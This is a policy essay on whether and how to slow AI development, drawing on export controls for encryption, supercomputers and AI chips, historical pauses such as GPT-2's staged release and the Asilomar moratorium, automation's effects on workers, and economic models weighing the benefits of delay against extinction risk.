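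In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption of any key length to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code after notifying officials. By then foreign competitors, cheap code-breaking machines and the growth of online shopping had weakened the case for the old limits, and the government risked losing to Bernstein in court.

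### High-performance computers and the moving threshold

The government also restricted fast computers, which help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and sorted countries into tiers. The third tier included China, Russia, India and about 50 others. This table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to a civilian buyer there:

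| Date announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, equivalent to doubling about every 16 months. Most of the rise came in five increases within 30 months, as officials caught up with machines already on sale.

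Such limits become outdated as ordinary computers get faster. If an ordinary processor doubles in speed every 18 months, it reaches a limit set at ten times its present speed in 18 × log₂10 months, or about five years. A server with four such processors is already nearly two doublings ahead, so it reaches the limit about three years sooner. Businesses bought thousands of such servers. Buyers could also connect several machines below the limit to get much of the performance of one above it.

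In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, passed 2,000 MTOPS, the lower limit that applied to military buyers in these countries. Apple advertised it as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon. President Clinton had already announced a higher limit in July, but Congress required a 180-day wait before such changes took effect. Congress had tightened the rules in 1997 after Russian nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers without licences. Its concern was reasonable, but the wait lasted a third of the time processors took to double in speed.

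For most buyers, the computer controls therefore delayed access by months, until the government next raised the limit. The controls could delay access for longer to the few machines far above the limit, which only a handful of firms made, but that delay ended when the buyer could build its own. In 2015 the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade China's fastest supercomputer. A year later China had a new supercomputer, the fastest in the world, with processors designed in China.

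### AI chips since 2022

The rules on AI chips started out stricter than those on computers, but they too have changed repeatedly:

| Date | US rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips that are both very fast and quick at exchanging data with other chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Licence for very fast chips whatever their connections | Nvidia designed the slower H20 |
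| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 as well | The US relented in July, but China then restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for the H200, much faster than the H20 | Very few had arrived by July, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first in August |
| November 2026 | Licence to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence |

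The H800 was nearly as useful as the H100 for many kinds of training, so for the first year the rule did little more than change which Nvidia chip China bought. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, suppliers legally delivered about a million Nvidia chips to China in 2024, most of them versions designed to stay under the limits. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, reportedly made 200,000 AI chips that year.

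Nvidia's H200 chip is the best recent test of permitted sales. A US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came the next month, under Chinese import licences. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

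Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping, without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion buys only about 90,000 chips at around $27,000 each. But if the stockpile is even roughly that large, then by the autumn the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, was delaying their access more than the US government was.

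The controls have cost American firms sales. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the 2025 restriction, and Nvidia then wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on stock it could no longer sell there. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has since fallen below 60%, according to *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* (Tom's Hardware). Part of that fall is due to Beijing's preference for local suppliers, which the American controls strengthened but did not create.

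### Smuggled and rented chips

The largest estimate-based study of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports alleged had left legal supply chains, nearly 300,000 in total, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the amount each sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and anything from 10% to 80% seemed possible.

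Trade records support the finding that smuggling is happening on a large scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In the largest criminal case, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified three likely routes, including direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes.

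A seller's checks may catch little, as the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, four days after a change of ownership, and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then bought billions of dollars of chips, with the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal do-not-sell list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

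Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He wrote in his testimony that no company could stop smuggling on its own (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

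Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to stop most of this. It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for exports to American companies' own data centres there.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rental threshold as a combined chip score of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, which would need more than a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The limit is low enough to affect frontier training, unless a company can rent just under it from many unconnected data centres. Online shops and social networks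 can still rent chips for recommending products and posts, and inspectors may struggle to tell whether those chips are also training something else.

### What the controls did to Chinese AI

China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share higher, at about an eighth, because it also counts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

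Domestic production can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment are a large part of the reason. David Feith, who argues that the controls work, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages of computing power.

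None of this shows how many chips China would have had without the controls. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so they would probably be ahead anyway. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, about four times what China could make this year after adjusting for performance. That would also exceed Epoch's median estimate of all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Licensing decisions may therefore affect China's chip supply more than smuggling does.

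The effect on Chinese models looks smaller than the effect on chips. If computing power doubles every year, a country with a seventh as much is nearly three years behind. Yet in January Demis Hassabis estimated that Chinese models were only about six months behind. The comparison is crude because a country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much its best developer can use. But algorithms spread more easily than chips, and developers can learn from each other's models.

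*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and compensated with more efficient methods. The models' success is evidence that the 2022 rules did not have a large effect. It is weaker evidence about the later rules, which would have stopped DeepSeek from buying those chips.

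Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, suggest that a gap remains on harder tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave it 41 recent flaws in browser software, and it failed to run its own code on the target with any of them. The best closed models succeeded with about 20. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards. The results can't show whether a shortage of chips caused the gap, or how much wider stricter enforcement would have made it.

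### From model weights to a running model

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended export controls from chips to model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open models. It also sorted countries into three groups, giving 18 close allies unrestricted access to chips and limiting access for most others. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after objections from industry and from allies in the middle group. It repealed the rule in November 2026, which removed model weights from the control list.

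Between those two dates, the government used export law to restrict access to a frontier model directly. The June 2026 order to Anthropic went beyond the repealed rule because it covered foreigners who used a model on Anthropic's servers without receiving the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, but mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix the problem.

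The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter cited two powers, one over emerging technologies and one over items that might reach foreign military intelligence. But Commerce had published three opinions since 2009 saying that remote use of software is not an export. The House had passed a bill to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the order lasted 18 days, so the courts had little time to settle the question.

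Even a short-lived order can make foreign customers look for alternatives. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the United States could deny others its GPS signal, and Europe, Russia and China each paid for its own system.

### What carries over to slowing AI at home

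A domestic limit on computing power would resemble the chip controls more than the encryption controls. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and chips, unlike encryption software, can't be copied over the internet. The US government would find it easier to inspect a data centre in Texas than one in Malaysia. Smuggling would matter less, though companies might move training abroad.

The export record also suggests how to write such a limit. Companies will build to just below any threshold, as Nvidia did with the H800, so officials should count the computing power in use and not only the type of chip. They also need a quick way to revise the threshold. The 180-day wait Congress required was awkward when processors doubled in speed every 18 months, and AI capabilities have recently improved faster than that.

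Published model weights are more like encryption software. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work only if applied at the right points in the supply chain. An American rule requiring a licence to publish weights might also face the argument Bernstein made about source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

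Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it slows development at home, so that Chinese developers gain less from the delay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months. McGuire expects Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

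None of these controls would slow job losses in the United States. An American insurer can buy the newest model and replace its claims clerks whether or not a Chinese insurer can do the same. The June order did cut off American employers, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from the rest. Chip controls could even speed up automation at home a little. When chips are scarce, those that manufacturers can't sell to China can go to American data centres, which can then run more AI for American employers.

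## Staged releases and research moratoria: what the time was used for

Export controls keep a product from particular buyers, but companies, scientists and regulators have also temporarily withheld new technologies from almost everyone, usually to find out how dangerous they were. How much a delay achieved depended on what people did during it, what condition ended it and whether others went ahead anyway.

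### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest over nine months. The last version came out on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019).

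| Parameters | Published in 2019 | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | not reported |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four outside partners. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small difference between the last two scores as a reason for publishing the largest version. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

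OpenAI's staff also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly after the first press coverage, but found nobody writing code to do it. They couldn't watch governments or skilled criminals, the groups they considered most capable of misuse, so their findings applied mainly to amateurs.

The company had less success detecting machine-written text. Its detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then on a website with 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, it would flag 95 posts correctly and 495 wrongly. More than four in five flags would be mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a usable system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

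By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version over five times as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding. A student in Munich planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers, while students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. By November, other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

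Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy no longer worked as a release strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the model. They expected staged release to hinder mainly people with low or moderate skills. They also found it hard to learn how far other groups had progressed, and they had to negotiate a separate legal agreement with each partner.

It is hard to credit the delay with preventing much harm. Few people tried to misuse the smaller versions, but spammers had little reason to, because GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages. The delay did produce useful research. But from August OpenAI planned to publish the largest version unless misuse or a partner's findings changed its mind, and it didn't say how much misuse that would take.

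A staged release can also end early by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Adding outside testers raises the risk of a leak. Testers may also soften their criticism to keep their access, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should choose them. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, and for the GPT-5.6 preview in 2026 it shared its list of partners with the government.

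### Why drug approval works for drugs

OpenAI would have needed a reason not to publish GPT-2. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell anything. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, usually through three phases of trials:

1. Phase 1 tests doses and safety on about 20 to 100 people over several months.
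2. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients, for up to two years, to see whether it seems to work.
3. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients, over one to four years.

Each phase of a drug trial exposes more people than the one before and starts only after that one has gone well. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and 25–30% of those get through phase 3. About 6% of the drugs that enter trials pass all three.

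Drug approval works partly because a drug is a defined product. The FDA approves a particular substance, at stated doses, for stated diseases. Researchers can measure whether patients who take the drug recover or fall ill, and compare them with similar patients who don't. The FDA can legally refuse approval if the results are poor.

Frontier models lack most of this. Developers update them often, and customers connect them to tools and data that the testers never saw. The same model may draft letters for a law firm and search for security flaws for a bank, so no single outcome shows whether it works. Once a model is on sale everywhere, economists have no untreated group for comparison. No US law gives an agency a general power to refuse a release. Congress could change that, which would be much easier than turning a general-purpose model into a defined product.

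Testing for rare failures is harder too. If a harm doesn't appear in n independent trials, that suggests its true rate is below about 3/n, because a harm at that rate would go unseen only about 5% of the time. A side effect that appears in none of 3,000 patients, for example, probably affects fewer than one in 1,000. But if people have a billion conversations a day with a model, one dangerous failure per million conversations means 1,000 failures a day. Testers would need about three million conversations without a failure to rule out that rate. Even that many wouldn't account for deliberate misuse, because attackers search for prompts that cause failures.

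The FDA's delay of thalidomide protected Americans, but it is also a warning about what testing can catch, because the decisive evidence of harm came from countries that had already allowed the drug. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence that it was safe. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States.

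*Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that governments seriously consider requiring approval for frontier AI, after some preparatory steps. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. These devices typically do one job, such as marking suspicious areas on a scan, so approval can suit narrow AI products. Regulators could more realistically approve particular high-risk uses of a frontier model, or test it for a few dangerous abilities, than certify the whole model as safe.

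### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread drug resistance or cancer genes. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) traces the first conference on these dangers, in 1973, to an experiment planned by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford.

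In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into DNA that could infect bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) recounts that the letter asked only for care with other animal DNA. The letter also proposed that during the pause the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, set up a committee to study the hazards and write rules, and that scientists from many countries meet to discuss them.

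Seven months later, about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast. They agreed that most of the work should resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required laboratory coats and banned eating at the bench, and the highest required airlocks and showers. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments stayed on hold, including cloning genes from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make harmful products.

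Conference participants wanted precautions to start strict and change as evidence came in, and that is what happened. The NIH issued detailed guidelines in July 1976, and it could withhold funding from laboratories that ignored them. One containment level required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the rules became looser. A high-security laboratory that European scientists planned in Heidelberg soon became unnecessary.

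The moratorium had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004). Some Europeans suspected that the Americans would keep exploring their early results while persuading others to stop. The Soviet Union, however, was a serious exception, because it was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). A voluntary pause among scientists who publish their work can't reveal or stop a programme like that.

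### The virus-research funding pause of 2014

Forty years later, in October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that it reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. It also asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause followed mistakes at a federal laboratory that summer that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and a long dispute over experiments that made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Influenza researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause on those experiments in January 2012, but it lasted a year.

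The 2014 pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. Laboratories abroad or with private money were free to continue. During the pause, the NIH commissioned a risk and benefit analysis of more than 1,000 pages, and an advisory board held public meetings and recommended a system of review. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky grant applications one by one.

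The new procedure didn't settle which experiments were too dangerous. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the policy didn't explain when officials should "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment would make a virus more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for such work.

### Why the 1974 moratorium has the better reputation

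| | GPT-2 | Drug approval | Recombinant DNA | Virus research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | Larger versions of a model | Sale of a new drug | Two kinds of experiments | Federal funding for some experiments |
| By whom | Its developer | A regulator | The scientists themselves | The US government |
| For how long | 9 months | Usually several years | 7 months, longer for a few experiments | 38 months |
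| Work done meanwhile | Monitoring, detection, surveys | Trials on patients | Containment rules, safer bacteria | Risk analysis, public meetings |
| Ended by | The developer's own decision | Good enough trial results | Agreement on precautions | A new review procedure |
| Did others go ahead? | Yes, within months | Sometimes, in other countries | Not openly | They were free to |

In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025), the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall call the outcome of the 1974 moratorium a "remarkable success story". Berg credits the scientists for raising the alarm themselves. They acted quickly and let reporters listen, before an entrenched opposition had formed. Their motives weren't purely selfless. According to Michigan Public (2025), lawyers at Asilomar had warned them that others would step in if they didn't take the lead in being careful. Congress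 considered several bills on the research during the 1970s but passed none.

The scientists also had an easier problem. They could make most experiments safer by using weakened bacteria and still learn what they wanted to know. Many of the virus experiments paused in 2014 were meant to find out what makes a virus spread, so removing the danger would often have defeated their purpose. That pause also followed years of public argument, which made consensus harder to reach.

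The moratorium on recombinant DNA research also benefited from luck. Imperiale and Casadevall think the original fears were greatly overstated, and by 2004 scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. If the danger was always that small, the moratorium may not have prevented any accidents. Its main benefits were public trust and a common set of rules, and it delayed research only briefly.

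Critics say the discussion at Asilomar was too narrow. The organisers excluded biological weapons from the agenda. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons and could have explained the threat. Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the meeting reinforced the idea that only scientists with relevant expertise should guide the rules for new technologies, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's legacy as self-regulation by scientists, more than any particular rule.

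Berg answered such criticism by saying that the wider ethical questions were still far off in 1975, while the risk to laboratory workers was immediate. He also doubted that the same approach would work on later controversies, which involve more money and deeper moral disagreement. AI companies have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did, and they have no single funder like the NIH that could withdraw their funding.

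### Telephone operators, one city at a time

Telephone switching was automated slowly enough to show what gradual automation does to workers, though no one delayed it deliberately. Operators originally connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Over the next decades AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, introduced dial telephones and mechanical switches, which let callers place local calls themselves. Mechanical switches served 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but AT&T didn't finish the conversion until 1978.

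It converted one city at a time, and similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to isolate the effect on workers. They studied more than 2,800 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They compared young women in each city before and after the switch, using cities that hadn't switched to account for national trends.

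After the switch, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50–80%, which eliminated almost 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in those cities. But the overall employment rate of these women didn't fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed such workers locally before, and others worked in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, though they couldn't rule out a change of 10% either way.

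Women who were already operators did worse. To follow them through marriages and changes of name, the researchers used family trees that genealogists had linked to census records. They found about 27,000 operators this way and compared them with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years after the first census:

- Operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities.
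- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job.
- Those still working had moved to occupations that paid about 5% less on average, while operators in other cities had moved up by 8%.

Gradual automation therefore protected newcomers much better than people with years in the job. This is partly because the change was sudden in each place. Automation took 60 years nationally, but a small city usually switched to machines all at once. An operator in Lowell who kept her job until 1939 had more time than one in Lawrence, but the switch was no more gradual for her.

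AT&T could have softened the change through staff turnover, which reached 40% a year. Preparing an exchange took two to three years. If 40% of operators left each year and the company replaced them only with temporary staff, 64% of the permanent staff would have gone after two years and 78% after three, close to the size of the cuts. This is an upper estimate because older operators, who lost the most, left less often.

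New jobs also depended on a healthy economy. In the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after the switch. This supports the argument from the economic theory of gradual automation that timing matters most when displaced workers have few job openings.

### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

In October 1960 dockworkers on the US Pacific coast negotiated compensation for automation instead of a delay. The work rules of their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, limited the size of loads and required large crews. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union let employers introduce labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. For instance, employers could bring machines into a ship's hold and remove an equal number of men, as long as four men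 remained.

In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund paid for early retirement and other benefits. It also guaranteed registered workers a certain number of hours' pay each week if the new methods reduced their work. The guarantee didn't cover work lost to a fall in trade, and benefits would be cut if the fund ran short. The employers could reduce their contributions by up to $13,650, about one day's share of the annual payment, for each day that the union stopped work in breach of the agreement.

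Cargo grew so fast in the 1960s that the pay guarantee was hardly tested. Air Freight News (2023) credits the agreement with helping West Coast ports benefit from container shipping, while workers on the East and Gulf coasts resisted automation and their ports gained less. Growing trade with Asia would have favoured the West Coast anyway, so the agreement explains only part of its ports' gain.

The agreement covered only fully registered dockworkers and clerks who already had jobs. Casual workers and young men who would have joined later got no guarantee. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, which draws on an interview with a former union official, criticises the agreement for speeding up the work and dividing the workforce into ranks. The agreement did, however, prohibit imposing onerous workloads on individuals.

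The dockworkers could bargain because employers couldn't easily mechanise without changing the work rules. Few office workers can do the same, since most have no union and their employers can subscribe to an AI model without asking them. A government could still copy part of the dockworkers' deal by letting automation proceed and charging the firms that benefit to pay for a fund for the people affected.

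### What this says about delaying AI

Each of the six cases involved one product, a few kinds of experiments or a single occupation. A general-purpose model affects many occupations at once, including typing and secretarial work, where many women who would once have become operators found jobs instead. So the recovery in the 1920s and 1930s is weak evidence that displaced office workers would find new jobs as easily now.

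The cases suggest that a delay can help with questions that can be answered within months. Biologists were able to agree within seven months on how to contain bacteria, and tests of a model's hacking ability take even less time. But no review could have discovered within nine months how dial telephones would affect operators; Feigenbaum and Gross needed census records from four decades to study that effect.

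Neither labour case tests whether slower automation is better for workers. The telephone study compares cities that had automated with cities that hadn't, and its results for existing operators come only from smaller cities, where the change was usually sudden. The Pacific agreement combined mechanisation with compensation during a shipping boom, so nobody can separate their effects.

Staged access to AI could provide better evidence if it were designed to do so. A developer might give a new model to a randomly chosen group of employers six months before the rest, and economists could compare hiring in the two groups. The comparison would be imperfect because employers in the second group could use older models or lose customers to the first group. But it would measure a particular model's effect on jobs, and AT&T's scattered timetable shows how much economists can learn when similar places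 get a technology at different times.

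## What delay costs: lost benefits, foreign rivals and the need for coordination

Biologists gave up little in 1974 when they postponed a few kinds of experiments for seven months. Slowing frontier AI would mean giving up more, because hospitals, factories and security teams all use the same models and developers in other countries could keep going.

### Medicine, output and cyber defence

Delay may set back medical research the most. In the September essay in which he called for pacing, Amodei also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

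That forecast is optimistic and comes from someone who sells AI, so take a smaller benefit. Suppose AI-designed treatments eventually prevent half of the world's roughly 10 million cancer deaths a year. The number prevented climbs as treatments reach more patients, then levels off at 5 million a year. If a delay moves this whole curve back by six months, the cost is

5 million deaths a year × 0.5 years = 2.5 million deaths

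however quickly or slowly the curve climbs.

Holding back a single model for six months would probably lead to far fewer deaths, because researchers would still have the previous model. If it helped them two-thirds as much as the new one, they would fall only two months behind, which would mean about 830,000 additional deaths. New drugs also need years of trials, and if hospitals are already testing as many as they can, a drug that researchers discover six months later may reach patients only slightly later.

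The same calculation applies to economic output. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If AI eventually raises that by 10%, a six-month delay costs $1.5 trillion. Daron Acemoglu forecasts a much smaller gain of about 0.7% over a decade, which would put the cost of the same delay at about $100 billion. Slower automation would also offset some of the loss, since it can shorten the time displaced workers spend without a job.

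Cyber defence depends on who gets a capable model first. Suppose attackers will be able to download a model as good as the best American one seven months after the American model is finished. If defenders get the American model at once, they have seven months to find and repair flaws in their software. A six-month release delay leaves them one month. Staged access avoids this loss of time for the defenders who get the model early. Slowing training also shortens the head start, unless the developer of the downloadable model slows down too.

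### How the sum changes if delay prevents a catastrophe

The delay could also save lives if safety researchers use the six months to make human extinction less likely. The 2.5 million deaths in the cancer example are 0.03% of the 8.2 billion people alive. On average, the delay therefore prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,300.

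The smaller the catastrophe, the more a delay has to reduce its probability to break even. For a pandemic that would kill 50 million people, the reduction has to be 5 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of six months. People who take extinction seriously can therefore support a delay that looks wasteful to someone worried about large accidents, even if both accept the same estimate of the benefits lost.

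Nobody can measure the chance of extinction to within 0.03 points. The calculation also assumes that people use the extra time well. A delay that lets a less careful developer take the lead could lead to more deaths and raise the risk of extinction.

### Growth against existential risk

The economist Charles Jones put this trade-off into a model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). A society uses AI for T years and then stops. While it uses AI, consumption grows at a rate g, but each year there is also a probability δ that AI kills everyone. The society chooses T to maximise

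e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving, and the second is people's wellbeing at the consumption they have reached, starting from 1. The society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk. That happens when

v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, so the society should stop when v reaches 10. He puts v at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. How fast it rises makes an enormous difference:

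| Extra wellbeing from each doubling of consumption | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as from the last doubling | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as from the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| A quarter as much as from the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The annual risk in this model is fixed, so waiting does no good by itself. But if people used a delay to halve the risk to 0.5% a year, in the middle row they could then use AI for 11 years and triple their consumption. Their expected gain in wellbeing from AI would almost quadruple.

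Jones also considers AI that extends life. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so people in the model would accept a much larger extinction risk, roughly 25% or more, if AI halved their ordinary risk of dying.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes that argument further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in which he counts only people alive today. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of about 40. On average, they would then live longer even if the chance that superintelligence killed everyone were as high as 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety research, and many of them favour moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before putting it to full use. His conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations.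 Extinction would prevent them from existing, and a reader who gives them any substantial weight will accept far less risk.

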